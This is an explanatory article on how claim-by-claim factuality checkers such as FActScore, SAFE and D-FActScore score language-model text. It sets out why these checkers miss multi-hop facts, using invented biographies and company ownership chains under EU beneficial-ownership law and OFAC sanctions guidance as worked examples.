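# Multi-hop facts and the limits of checking generated text one claim at a time

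## Checking one claim at a time, and what a multi-hop fact is

Claim-by-claim checking, which research papers usually call "decompose-then-verify", measures how much of a text is true. A program splits the text into short statements, looks for evidence on each one, decides whether the evidence supports it, and reports the share that are supported. Researchers and AI companies use the method mainly on long answers from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These answers often mix correct details with invented ones.

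Checking one claim at a time works best on facts that stand alone, such as the year a bridge opened. Researchers call a fact multi-hop if it follows only from several linked facts together. For example, finding out who ultimately controls a company may require tracing control through a chain of other companies. A checker that judges each statement alone can accept a false multi-hop claim, reject a true one, or fail to list such a claim for checking at all.

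### How FActScore works

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, gave the method the form most later tools follow. They asked language models to write biographies of 183 people and measured how much of each biography was supported by English Wikipedia. People did the checking first, at about $4 per biography. The automated version has four steps.

The program cuts the biography into sentences and passes each one to a language model, which is told to break it into "independent facts". Each result is an atomic claim, a short statement meant to carry one piece of information. For every claim, a search program picks five passages from the person's Wikipedia page. A second language model receives the passages and the claim, followed by the question "True or False?". The program then averages the verdicts.

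That average is the text's factual precision, the share of its claims that the evidence supports:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[\,C \text{ supports } a\,]$$

Here *y* is the text, *A<sub>y</sub>* is the list of claims in it, |*A<sub>y</sub>*| is their number, and *C* is the source of evidence. The bracket is 1 when *C* supports the claim and 0 otherwise. A model's FActScore is the mean of *f(y)* over the prompts it answers, so refusals do not lower the score. Omissions do not lower it either, so a cautious text with few claims can score very well.

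An invented biography illustrates the arithmetic: "Ilse Korvan is a Dutch engineer. She studied in Delft, graduated in 1983 and designed the Maren Barrier, a tidal gate that opened in 1994. The barrier protects the town of Veldhaven." Suppose Korvan's encyclopedia page covers her studies and her work on the barrier but never mentions Veldhaven.

| Claim | Evidence on Korvan's page | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
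| Korvan is Dutch | Yes | Supported |
| Korvan is an engineer | Yes | Supported |
| Korvan studied in Delft | Yes | Supported |
| Korvan graduated in 1983 | The page gives 1986 | Not supported |
| Korvan designed the Maren Barrier | Yes | Supported |
| The Maren Barrier is a tidal gate | Yes | Supported |
| The Maren Barrier opened in 1994 | Yes | Supported |
| The barrier protects Veldhaven | None | Not supported |

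Six of eight claims pass, so the factual precision is 6/8, or 0.75. This score depends partly on how finely the splitter divides the text. If it had also listed "Korvan designed a tidal gate", the score for the same text would be 7/9, or about 0.78. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) point out in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* that splitting has no natural stopping point, since a claim that California banned plastic bags can be reduced to "California has implemented a ban" and then to "California exists".

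The method spread partly because a single verdict on a whole text, or even on a sentence, is too coarse. Min and colleagues found that sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT contained 4.4 claims on average, and that 40 per cent of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. A rule that fails any text containing an error would give zero to a biography with two thirds of its claims right and also to one with a tenth right.

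Claim-level verdicts also show where the errors are. In a small editing experiment, Min and colleagues had ChatGPT correct biographies it had written, using Wikipedia passages. When the model also received a list of the claims with a human verdict on each, its score for finding the wrong words rose from 43.9 to 63.5 out of 100.

The best automated variants came within two percentage points of the human score, so the team could use them to rate 6,500 biographies that would have cost $26,000 to check by hand. The scores were close partly because wrong verdicts cancelled out. On ChatGPT's biographies, one variant gave a score of 58.7 per cent, against 58.3 from human checkers, but its F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) for identifying individual unsupported claims was only 70.5 out of 100. Each multi-hop fact is a single claim among the 35 or so in a typical biography,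 so a wrong verdict on one barely changes the overall score.

### What SAFE changed

In the example above, the claim about Veldhaven failed only because the evidence was on another page. FActScore makes the same mistake in practice. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that correctly named Taylor Hackford as the director of *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore marks this claim as unsupported because the director's name appears on the film's Wikipedia page but not on Flaherty's. Human annotators can make this mistake too. Min and colleagues found that their annotators had wrongly rejected a claim that Zamfir Arbore worked for the newspaper *Românul*. The newspaper's page confirms the claim, but Arbore's own page omits it.

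*Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., 2024) introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. SAFE keeps FActScore's splitting and averaging but searches Google for evidence. For each claim, a language model writes search queries one at a time, five by default, and reads the results of each before writing the next. It then gives a verdict. SAFE also drops claims that are irrelevant to the user's question. The claim about Veldhaven would probably pass under SAFE, and Korvan's biography would then score 7/8.

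The other large change is decontextualisation, which means rewriting an extracted claim so that a reader can understand it without the surrounding text. "The barrier protects Veldhaven" is a poor search query because it doesn't identify the barrier. SAFE sends each claim back to a language model with the whole answer, and the model replaces vague references with names, so this claim becomes "The Maren Barrier protects Veldhaven."

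It is hard to tell when a rewritten claim carries enough context. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulation. The extracted claim "John Smith supports government regulations" reads well by itself, but a checker might find Smith opposing regulation in health care and call the claim false, even though the original sentence was true. To test a claim, Metropolitansky and Larson propose writing the fullest possible version of it, searching for evidence on both versions, and treating the missing context as a fault only if it changes the outcome.

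Recent papers disagree about whether a separate rewriting step is still worthwhile. Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FaStfact*, call such checks and revisions a "redundant legacy practice", arguing that newer models can extract clear claims in one go. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) reports modest gains even with Gemini-3-Pro, a far stronger model than those of 2023. Explicit decontextualisation raised the F1 score for claim extraction by 2 points, and doing it in a separate stage from splitting gained 3 points over doing both at once.

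Searching more widely helped. Zhao and colleagues had three people with full internet access judge 786 claims from biographies. FActScore matched their majority verdict on 70 per cent of the claims and SAFE on 84 per cent. Repeating the search seems less useful. Zhao and colleagues' own tool, which checks Wikipedia and then makes a single web search, reached 89 per cent, and they noticed that SAFE's five queries often returned the same pages.

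### Pipelines in use in 2025 and 2026

AI companies use the same design to report on their products. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), its safety report on the GPT-5 models, OpenAI had an earlier model, o3, list the claims in each answer as self-contained sentences. Other copies of o3 then received the claims in batches of ten, with instructions to check them "one by one" using at most three web searches for each. These copies also received the original question and answer, and could excuse a claim that had been garbled in the splitting. OpenAI's checker has more context than FActScore's, but it still returns a separate verdict on each claim.

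Error rates have fallen a long way since 2023. In the original FActScore study, 58 per cent of the claims in ChatGPT's biographies were supported. On FActScore's prompts, OpenAI's GPT-5 report gives false-claim rates of 1.0 per cent for gpt-5-thinking and 5.7 per cent for o3, both with web access. The two studies used different checkers and evidence, so their results are only roughly comparable. Even at a rate of 1 per cent, if errors fell at random, about one in three answers with 40 claims would contain at least one error.

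OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) shows that the accuracy of individual claims can improve much more than the accuracy of whole answers. On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23 per cent more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's. Its answers contained an error only 3 per cent less often, because it made more claims in each answer.

Research tools follow the same pattern. FaStfact takes several sentences at a time, has the model judge easy claims from memory, and checks the rest against whole web pages. In August 2026, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026, *ElementCheck*) compared a new checker with SAFE, FaStfact and other systems. They object to routinely splitting every sentence, partly because some claims need "multi-hop or more fine-grained analysis over multiple pieces of evidence". Their checker judges simple sentences whole and splits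 only the complicated ones.

### Links, hops and bridge entities

A link is one stated relation between two entities. Two links from the Korvan example are:

- Korvan designed the Maren Barrier.
- The Maren Barrier protects Veldhaven.

Together they yield a third statement: Korvan designed a structure that protects Veldhaven. This is a derived conclusion, a statement that follows from several links together though no single source need state it. The Maren Barrier is the bridge entity, the one that the two links share and through which they connect. A hop is one link that must be used to reach a conclusion, so this conclusion takes two hops. (Papers do not all count hops in the same way, and "two-hop" in one may not match "two-hop" in another.)

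A multi-hop fact is one that can be verified only by combining two or more links. Whether a fact is multi-hop depends on the available evidence. If a local newspaper had printed "Korvan's gate keeps Veldhaven dry", a checker that found the article could verify the claim from that one passage.

A long sentence is not necessarily multi-hop. Metropolitansky and Larson use the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". This sentence lists two facts and is true exactly when both are true, so we can check it by splitting it into a claim about California and a claim about New York without losing anything.

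"Korvan designed a barrier that protects Veldhaven" looks similar but behaves differently. A careless splitter might turn it into "Korvan designed a barrier" and "A barrier protects Veldhaven". Suppose now that the Maren Barrier protects some other town, and that an older gate by another engineer protects Veldhaven. Both claims are then true and the sentence is false. In logical notation, with *D* for "designed", *P* for "protects", *k* for Korvan and *v* for Veldhaven, the sentence is

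$$\exists x\,\big(D(k,x) \wedge P(x,v)\big)$$

while the two claims amount only to

$$\exists x\,D(k,x) \;\wedge\; \exists y\,P(y,v).$$

The sentence is true only if both parts refer to the same barrier, but the split claims could each be true of a different barrier. If both claims name the Maren Barrier and both are true, they do establish the conclusion. Decontextualisation can add that name, but only when the text gives it somewhere, and someone still has to combine the two claims.

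### Three ways the check can fail

Some multi-hop errors are easy to catch. Min and colleagues report that the search assistant Perplexity named James II as a grandfather of William Waldegrave. According to Wikipedia, James II was the grandfather of the first Earl Waldegrave, and William's father later held that title. The assistant had skipped a person in the chain. The annotators caught the mistake because the biography stated the result as a single claim and one Wikipedia passage set out the whole chain. Such errors are harder to catch when either condition is missing.

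The tool may never extract the relation. If it splits one sentence at a time, it cannot produce a claim whose two halves are in different sentences, so nobody checks the connection. The table above includes both links about the Maren Barrier but not the conclusion about Korvan and Veldhaven. Wan and colleagues identify this as a weakness of the design that a better model would not fix, and Liu and colleagues counted such lost relations in their work on the extraction system VeriFact (2025).

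For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers compared 410 claims extracted by a splitter with the 15 answers they came from. One claim misreported its answer, 13 could not be understood alone, and only 3 claims were missing. Wan and colleagues, who also counted repetitions, opinions and vague wording as faults, found 39 extraction problems in a SAFE run that produced 57 claims, but the run covered only one answer and many of the faults were clutter. The larger check is good evidence that a modern splitter accurately extracts what sentences state. It is weaker evidence about relations between sentences, because someone looking for missing claims may not list conclusions that the answer leaves readers to draw.

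A true conclusion may fail the check because no single passage states it. Korvan's page names the Maren Barrier but not the town of Veldhaven. If the barrier's page names the town but not the designer, neither page alone proves the claim "Korvan designed a structure that protects Veldhaven". *Verification Without Sufficiency* (2026) attributes this to the assumption that every passage is "a sufficient premise", which is false for the passage that carries the second hop. SAFE's repeated searches could in principle find both pages, but the claim does not mention the barrier, so the model has to discover this bridge entity before it can search for it.

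Even systems for multi-hop questions can have this problem. The one in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) collects documents over several rounds of search, splits the answer into "independently verifiable factual statements", and scores each statement *c* by

$$R(c) = \max_{d \in D}\,\big[\mathrm{sim}(x,d)\cdot \mathrm{sim}(c,d)\big]_+$$

where *x* is the question, *D* is the set of documents, sim measures similarity of meaning, and the plus sign turns negative values into zero. The maximum picks out the one best document. If a statement needs two documents, the second adds nothing to its score, however relevant it is.

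A text may pass a claim-by-claim check even though its true claims together imply something false. For example, a text might state that Korvan designed the Maren Barrier, that a flood struck Veldhaven in 2003, and that Korvan retired that year. Most readers will conclude that the flood ended Korvan's career. If she retired for her health, the text is misleading but still scores 1.0, because all three claims are true.

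### The assumption behind the average

The formula for factual precision averages one term per claim, and each term depends only on that claim and the source. This assumes that claims can be judged independently. Two texts with the same claims therefore get the same score, even if they put the claims in a different order or imply different things by placing them side by side.

Min and colleagues list three formal assumptions: that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim has "an equal weight of importance", and that pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the tool, repeats them. Independence is not one of the three. It comes from the instruction to extract "independent facts". The closest the 2023 paper comes to a warning is a remark that the score may not suit nuanced human-written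 text that "includes intentional or implicit deception".

The guidelines for the human annotators in that study told them to read each claim in the context of its sentence. If a sentence said Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize while she was at the Sorbonne, they were to accept "Marie Curie was in Sorbonne University" only if she was there when she won. The guidelines also told them to reject half-truths that were "not literally false". When a claim turned out wrong, they could mark claims that built on it as irrelevant. For example, they found no support for the singer Ylona Garcia's appearance in *Maalaala Mo Kaya*, so they set aside the claim that *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a TV show. The automated checker receives only the claim and the passages, and answers true or false, so the human scores include some judgement of context that the automated scores don't.

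The assumption does little harm for biographies in one respect, because errors in them are nearly statistically independent. In biographies written by GPT-4o, Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.1 between errors in neighbouring claims and almost none between errors further apart. When they planted errors in the opening sentence, precision fell from 92.0 to 91.5 per cent in the second sentence and did not fall in the rest of the text.

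Statistical independence differs from logical independence, though. Knowing whether Korvan designed the barrier may not help us predict whether it protects Veldhaven, but a conclusion that combines the two claims still requires both to be true of the same barrier. Biographies rarely test this, since most of their claims concern one person and stand alone. Evaluations can easily leave out more connected material. For example, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), which trains a model to split claims in the way that best helps the checker, lists the absence of multi-hop benchmarks among its limitations.

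## Who controls a company: an ownership chain worked through

Company ownership involves connected facts of a kind that biographies rarely contain. A register can list every direct shareholding correctly without identifying who controls a company, because that requires adding up several shareholdings.

Take an invented group. P, a person, holds shares in two companies, A and B, which both hold shares in a third company, T:

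- P owns 60 per cent of A.
- P owns 60 per cent of B.
- A owns 30 per cent of T.
- B owns 25 per cent of T.

Other investors, with no ties to P or to each other, own the rest. P controls T even though it holds no shares in T directly and neither A nor B has a majority of T.

### Working out control

Bellomarini, Benedetti and colleagues (2020) wanted to help the Italian government spot foreign takeovers of strategic companies during the pandemic. Their paper, *COVID-19 and Company Knowledge Graphs*, gives a definition of control that a computer can apply. *x* controls *y* if *x* directly owns more than 50 per cent of *y*, or if *x* and the companies it controls together own more than 50 per cent of *y*.

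The definition is recursive, meaning that it uses the word "controls" to explain control. A program deals with this by working in rounds. It starts with a set that contains only P. In each round it looks at every company outside the set, adds up the shares that members of the set own in it, and lets the company in if the total exceeds half. It stops when a round adds nothing. In symbols:

$$C_0=\{P\},\qquad C_{k+1}=C_k\cup\Big\{z:\sum_{y\in C_k} w(y,z)>0.5\Big\}$$

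Here *C<sub>k</sub>* is the set after round *k*, and *w(y,z)* is the fraction of *z* that *y* owns.

| Round | Company | Shares owned by members of the set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 60% (P) | Joins |
| 1 | B | 60% (P) | Joins |
| 1 | T | 0% | Stays out |
| 2 | T | 30% (A) + 25% (B) = 55% | Joins |

No company is left for round three, so the program stops with T in the set. "P controls T" is a derived conclusion with two bridge entities, A and B. It is a four-hop fact if we count every link it needs, because removing any one of the four lowers the total to 30 or 25 per cent. In a paper that counts only the links on a path from P to T, it would be a two-hop fact.

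### The multiplied stake

Another common calculation multiplies the shares along each chain and adds the results:

$$0.6\times 0.30+0.6\times 0.25=0.18+0.15=0.33$$

P's multiplied stake in T is therefore 33 per cent. Bellomarini and colleagues call this "integrated ownership" and interpret it as a flow of dividends. If T pays out €100, and A and B pass on everything they receive, P gets €33. But P also decides how A and B vote, and together they cast 55 per cent of the votes in T. The 33 per cent is correct, but it measures P's share of the dividends rather than the votes P controls, so it is a mistake to conclude from it that P lacks control.

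The two numbers can differ by a lot. If a person owns 51 per cent of a company that owns 51 per cent of the next, and so on for four links, that person controls the last company with a multiplied stake of only 6.8 per cent. Conversely, someone who owns 45 per cent of a company directly, and 40 per cent of a firm that owns another 50 per cent of it, has a multiplied stake of 65 per cent but no control.

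### Scoring two paragraphs about T

Two example paragraphs state the four links correctly and differ only in their endings. The first ends "P controls T", which is true, and the second ends "T has no controlling owner", which is false. The scores below are factual precision, calculated as in FActScore.

| What the checker does with the ending | "P controls T" | "T has no controlling owner" |
|---|---|---|
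| Rejects it because no single source states it | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| Never extracts it | 4/4 | 4/4 |
| Judges it correctly | 5/5 | 4/5 |

The true and false paragraphs get the same score in the top two rows. A strong language model given all four register entries would probably add 30 and 25 correctly. But a claim-by-claim checker may never give the model all four, because the claim "P controls T" doesn't mention either bridge entity.

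Even a correct verdict on the false conclusion lowers the score by only one fifth, to 4/5. A paragraph that reached the right conclusion but gave B's stake in T as 26 per cent would get the same score. That error would make no difference to a bank deciding whether to accept T as a customer, because the bank will act on the conclusion.

Longer chains make this worse. A paragraph with ten true links and a false conclusion scores 10/11, or 0.91, compared with 0.8 for the paragraph with four. Reporting the conclusion's verdict separately would avoid this, but someone would first have to decide which claim is the conclusion.

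### The answer depends on the rule

A checker also needs to know which legal test a text relies on. European anti-money-laundering law, for example, requires companies to identify their "beneficial owners", the people who ultimately own or control them.

Until July 2027 the test comes from *Directive (EU) 2015/849 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015). It treats a holding of more than 25 per cent as an indication of indirect ownership by a person who controls the company or companies that hold it. P controls A and B, which together hold 55 per cent of T, so P meets the test. The directive lets member states choose a lower percentage. Its wording left some doubt about how to calculate an indirect share, and the EBA, the EU's banking authority, received a question about whether to do so by multiplying.

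An EU regulation adopted in 2024, published on the EU's law website, EUR-Lex, will apply from 10 July 2027. It lowers the threshold slightly, to 25 per cent "or more", and explicitly requires multiplying the holdings along each chain, then adding the results. P's 33 per cent meets the threshold. There is an exception for structures in which a person controls one layer and that layer has an ownership interest in the next. In those structures, anyone who controls a company with a direct ownership interest in T counts as a beneficial owner of T, whatever the multiplied figure.

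Small changes to the example separate the tests:

| Holdings in T | P controls T (recursive definition) | P's multiplied stake | P is a beneficial owner, 2015 directive | P is a beneficial owner, 2024 regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 30%, B 25% | Yes | 33% | Yes | Yes |
| A 30% only | No | 18% | Yes | Yes |
| B 25% only | No | 15% | No | Yes |

In the bottom row, the correct answer changes on 10 July 2027 even if nobody buys or sells a share, because B's 25 per cent falls just short of the directive's threshold but meets the regulation's. In the middle row, "P is a beneficial owner of T" is true and "P controls T" is false, so a checker that treats the two phrases as equivalent will get one of them wrong.

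Even with the original holdings, it is debatable whether P "controls" T in the regulation's sense. The regulation defines control through ownership as 50 per cent plus one of the shares or votes, held directly or indirectly, and P's multiplied stake is well below that. Indirect control requires direct control at each level, and neither A nor B controls T alone. But the regulation also counts a majority of the voting rights as control, and P can direct a majority through A and B. P is a beneficial owner under the regulation on any of these readings, but whether P "controls" T depends on the reading.

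Some forms of control do not appear as percentages. The regulation's list includes the right to appoint most of the board, veto rights, family relationships and arrangements in which one person holds shares for another.

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) applies a "50 Percent Rule" to companies owned by people under sanctions. OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) supplements the rule with advice on transfers that take place only on paper. If P came under sanctions and transferred the shares in A to a trust for a spouse, the records would show P with shares only in B, which holds only 25 per cent of T. Under the guidance, P may still have an interest in A. Warning signs include transfers to relatives, transfers close to the date of the sanctions, and evidence that the previous owner is still involved.

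In a real case OFAC describes, the Russian businessman Vladimir Potanin transferred a Cypriot company, Sentimare Enterprises, to four Liechtenstein foundations, each with one of his four young children as its only beneficiary. In June 2024 the United States sanctioned the company and the foundations because Potanin controlled them. A checker that looked only at formal ownership would have found the foundations and rejected the true claim that Potanin controlled the company. The guidance explains OFAC's approach but does not have the force of law, and OFAC says that no factor on its list is decisive.

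### A test on a central bank's ownership data

Language models make mistakes on ownership chains even after training on the data. Nishat, Coletta and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Aligning Knowledge Graphs and Language Models for Factual Accuracy*, using records from a large European central bank. They define control almost as we do above, and call a controller "ultimate" if no other company controls it.

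Their example asks who ultimately controls a bank with the invented name MyBank. Its shareholders are AlphaCorp (40 per cent), BetaCorp (24.5), Beta Corp Spa (24.5) and Alpha2Corp (11). BetaCorp controls AlphaCorp, which controls Beta Corp Spa and Alpha2Corp. BetaCorp is therefore the ultimate controller, and its group owns the whole bank.

A standard language model added AlphaCorp's 40 per cent to Alpha2Corp's 11 and named AlphaCorp as the controlling company. It missed the link from BetaCorp to AlphaCorp. A model that the team had fine-tuned (trained further) on the ownership data also named AlphaCorp. It confused BetaCorp with Beta Corp Spa, so it treated AlphaCorp's owner as AlphaCorp's subsidiary.

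Both wrong answers are close to the truth. AlphaCorp does control MyBank under the recursive definition, with 40 + 24.5 + 11 = 75.5 per cent, but it isn't at the top of the chain. The fine-tuned model confused two companies but still reached 75.5 per cent because they own equal stakes. A checker could confirm that total and that AlphaCorp controls MyBank, and still miss that the answer to the question is wrong.

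The team's remedy gives the model more than a company's name. They first train a graph embedding, which assigns each company a list of numbers based on its links to others. The method, TransE, adjusts the numbers until a company's list plus the list for a relation comes close to the list for the company at the other end of that relation:

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{owner}}+\mathbf{r}_{\text{controls}}\approx\mathbf{x}_{\text{owned}}$$

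BetaCorp and Beta Corp Spa have similar names but different links, so their embeddings should differ. A small extra network converts the embeddings into a form the language model can read, and the model receives them with the question. In the MyBank example, the model that received embeddings answered "BetaCorp".

The researchers then tested three open models on about 13,000 company ownership questions. The scores below show how often a model's answer exactly matched the reference answer. The comparison models were fine-tuned on the same questions and answers but had no embeddings.

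| Model | Without embeddings | With embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 0.648 | 0.713 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.380 | 0.488 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.766 | 0.901 |

Embeddings helped all three models, but it is less clear that they helped the models reason along a chain. The central bank's graph stores "control" and "ultimate control" as links separate from ownership, and the team wrote its questions from those links. So a model can answer "Who is the ultimate controller of Y?" by recalling a stored link, without adding up shares. TinyLlama, by far the smallest of the three, also scored highest, which suggests that success depended more on fitting the dataset than on general ability.

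The errors fit that explanation. The team examined 200 errors from each version of TinyLlama and found that the models often answered with a company common in the data. One such company, Orsini Spa, appeared in 37.5 per cent of these answers without embeddings and 15 per cent with them.

The study tests whether a model can answer questions, not whether it can check a text. Some questions come close to checking, such as "Is it true that X is the ultimate controller of Y?", but the exact-match scores combine them with open questions and questions that ask for a count. The model also receives the company's identity with each question, whereas a checker working on a finished report would have to find the claim and identify the companies itself. The three models are also small and old by 2026 standards, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

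### Computing the answer from a register

A more direct way to check "P controls T" is to calculate the answer. The checker recognises the sentence as a claim about control and turns it into a query with two names, a date and a rule. It matches each name to an entry in a company register, runs the recursive program on the recorded shareholdings, and compares the result with the sentence. Ordinary code does the arithmetic, so the language model only has to interpret the sentence.

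This approach suits control because one program covers every case. It also works when no document states the conclusion, if the register contains the links. Even without the register, the program can find contradictions within a text. If a text states the four links and then says that T has no controlling owner, running the program on the text's own figures shows the contradiction.

Two systems already do most of this for users' questions. *EICopilot* (Yun, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot that the Chinese company Baidu runs on its business search service. The chatbot turns a question into a database query, using similar past questions as examples. The team found that the search for examples tended to match company names rather than the type of question, so they hid the names during that search. A question about who controls one company would then bring up queries about who controls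 others.

In the team's tests, up to 82 per cent of the queries ran and gave the correct result. In the best version, 10 per cent contained a syntax error. A syntax error is detectable, but a query that runs and retrieves the wrong data gives a wrong answer with no warning. Fixed query templates lower this risk because the model fills in only the names and the date.

Capozzi and Helbing (2026), in *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis*, built a graph from seven years of notices in Switzerland's official commercial gazette. They search it mainly with fixed queries. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, chooses a query, reads the results and can try again, up to four times. Users can see each query and the records it returned.

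The researchers compared this system with ordinary passage search on 60 questions. The best passage search averaged 0.26 for correctness, and the graph system averaged 0.83. This matters for claim-by-claim checking because most checkers gather their evidence with some form of passage search. In a separate, larger set of questions, they traced 60 answers back to the original notices. The text of the notices directly supported only 14 of these answers, and the other 46 required combining that text with other evidence.

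Both systems answer questions, so a checker built on either would also have to find the claims in a text. If the text doesn't state the conclusion, or the splitter drops it, the checker has no query to run.

### Where registers fall short

Real ownership datasets are large, and all of them have gaps. *Uncovering Offshore Financial Centers* (Garcia-Bernardo, Fichtner and colleagues, 2017) used Orbis, a commercial database with some of the widest coverage.

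| Source | What it covers | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues | Companies worldwide, November 2015 | 98.3 million companies, 71.2 million ownership links |
| Bellomarini and colleagues | Unlisted Italian companies and their shareholders, 2018 | 7.0 million nodes, 6.25 million links |
| Capozzi and Helbing | Swiss gazette notices, 2018 to 2025 | Over 5 million nodes, 4.7 million links |
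| Yun and colleagues | Organisations registered in China | Hundreds of millions of nodes, billions of links |

Despite the Italian network's size, most questions about control involve only a handful of shareholdings, because the network is split into about 1.4 million separate clusters with five members on average. A few questions are much harder because the largest cluster has more than 1.5 million members.

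Ownership chains cross borders, but most national registers cover only one country. Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues counted at least 828 legal entities in 71 countries within the bank HSBC. The Orbis database covers rich countries better than poor ones and lacks many companies registered in Delaware, which does not require them to file the information. Secretive jurisdictions report less, so data is most likely to be missing where owners have the most reason to hide. The researchers also left out private individuals, so a person like P would not appear in their data. The Swiss gazette publishes events such as bankruptcies and changes of management, but may not give the percentage shareholdings this calculation needs.

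The four links prove that P controls T whoever owns the other 45 per cent, because the recursive program only adds companies to P's set. Proving that T has no controlling owner is much harder, because it requires knowing who owns nearly all the shares. If B were registered abroad and the register did not name its owner, the program would count only A's 30 per cent towards P's holding and wrongly report that P lacks control.

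A careful checker would therefore allow for a third verdict, "unknown". P's group definitely has 30 per cent of T, and the 25 per cent held by B might belong to it as well, so the total is either 30 or 55 per cent. "Unknown" is the right verdict here because only the higher figure is more than half. A checker can rule out control only when the known and uncertain shares add up to no more than half.

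A checker that fills gaps in ownership records by assumption can wrongly identify a controller. Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues adjusted the recorded stakes to allow for missing shareholders, which is reasonable for estimating flows of money between countries. But if a checker similarly scaled up T's known stakes from a total of 55 per cent to 100 per cent, A's 30 per cent would become 54.5 per cent, and A would appear to control T alone.

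**Dates.** A small sale can change who controls a company. If A sells six percentage points of T, the group's total falls from 55 to 49 per cent and P loses control, although P's multiplied stake only falls from 33 to 29.4 per cent. The 2024 EU regulation gives companies up to 28 days to report a change in their beneficial owners, so a register can lawfully be out of date for weeks. A report that was correct in March may also fail a check against June's register. To avoid this, the query must specify the date the text describes, and the register must keep its old entries.

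When Capozzi and Helbing build their graph, their program lowercases each name, removes punctuation, sorts the words alphabetically and joins them, so "Doe, John" and "John Doe" both become "doejohn". It links two records only if the results are identical. If only one of two records for the same person includes a middle initial, the program doesn't link them, which breaks a chain that should connect.

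This method would separate BetaCorp from Beta Corp Spa, since "betacorp" and "betacorpspa" differ. But if a writer shortened the subsidiary's name to "Beta Corp", the program would reduce it to "betacorp" and match it to the parent. Looser matching finds more candidates, but someone then has to choose between them. For example, "Baidu" fits several registered companies, and Yun and colleagues' chatbot asks the user which one they mean. An automatic checker has no user to ask. It could use registration numbers where a text provides them, and otherwise has to rely on context or return "unknown".

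**Circular holdings.** Companies sometimes own shares in themselves or in their own shareholders. Bellomarini and colleagues found almost 3,000 Italian companies that held some of their own shares, and the largest group of companies linked in a circle had 13 members. Circles do not trap the control program, because a company can join the set only once. They do complicate the multiplied stake. If T owned 10 per cent of itself, with A and B's holdings unchanged, each trip round the loop would add a tenth of the previous amount:

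$$0.33\times(1+0.1+0.01+\dots)=\frac{0.33}{0.9}\approx 0.367$$

Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues ignored loops to keep their chains finite, which in this example would give 33 per cent instead of 36.7.

Circular ownership can also leave a company with no ultimate controller. If two companies each own 60 per cent of the other, each controls the other under the recursive definition, so neither is an ultimate controller in Nishat and colleagues' sense. A text that names either one as the ultimate controller is wrong, even though the register shows that it owns a majority of the other.

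## True statements that add up to a false account

The misleading paragraph about company T contained a false sentence, "T has no controlling owner", so a checker with the right evidence could in principle catch it. Other texts mislead without any false sentence. Two experiments tested how checkers judge them. In one, the texts came from language models that had mixed up facts about people who share a name. In the other, researchers had a model retell stories with the events in the wrong order.

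### Two people with one name

Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, describe a biography of Dick Hanley. Wikipedia has pages for two people of that name, a swimmer and a figure in American football. The biography combines facts from both pages as if they were about one person, so a reader would conclude that the swimmer died in 1970, when it was the other Hanley who died that year. Each claim matches one of the two pages, so the biography's FActScore is 100 per cent.

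The mistake here is a wrong bridge entity. "Dick Hanley was a swimmer" and "Dick Hanley died in 1970" seem to be about the same person, so readers connect them. The central bank's model made a similar mistake when it confused BetaCorp with Beta Corp Spa. Decontextualisation doesn't help, because the name it would insert is the ambiguous one.

The risk depends on where the checker looks for evidence. Min and colleagues' program searched only the page of the person the biography was about. Chiang and Lee applied the definition of FActScore more literally and accepted support from any Wikipedia page. A checker that searches the whole web, like SAFE, runs the same risk. A wider search can confirm true claims that a narrower one would miss, such as the one about Veldhaven, but it also makes it easier to find support for a fact about the wrong person.

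### How D-FActScore works

Chiang and Lee's remedy is D-FActScore, short for Disambig-FActScore. It keeps FActScore's splitting and averaging and adds two steps between them.

The program first sorts the claims into groups. Two claims belong together if a reader with no outside knowledge might think they concern the same person. It then links each group to one real person and checks every claim in the group against that person's page alone:

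$$\text{D-FS}(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\sum_{a\in A_{y,i}}\mathbb{1}[\,C_i\text{ supports }a\,]$$

Here *A<sub>y</sub>* is the full list of claims, *N* is the number of groups, *A<sub>y,i</sub>* is group *i*, and *C<sub>i</sub>* is the page of the person linked to that group. The only change from factual precision is that *C<sub>i</sub>* replaces the whole source *C*.

The program chooses the person whose page supports the most claims in the group. Trying everyone in Wikipedia would take too long, so it considers only people who appear in the passages used to write the biography.

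Suppose a Dutch painter is also called Ilse Korvan, and a model writes: "Ilse Korvan is Dutch. She studied in Delft, designed the Maren Barrier and won a national painting prize."

| Claim | Engineer's page | Painter's page |
|---|---|---|
| Korvan is Dutch | Supports | Supports |
| Korvan studied in Delft | Supports | No support |
| Korvan designed the Maren Barrier | Supports | No support |
| Korvan won a national painting prize | No support | Supports |

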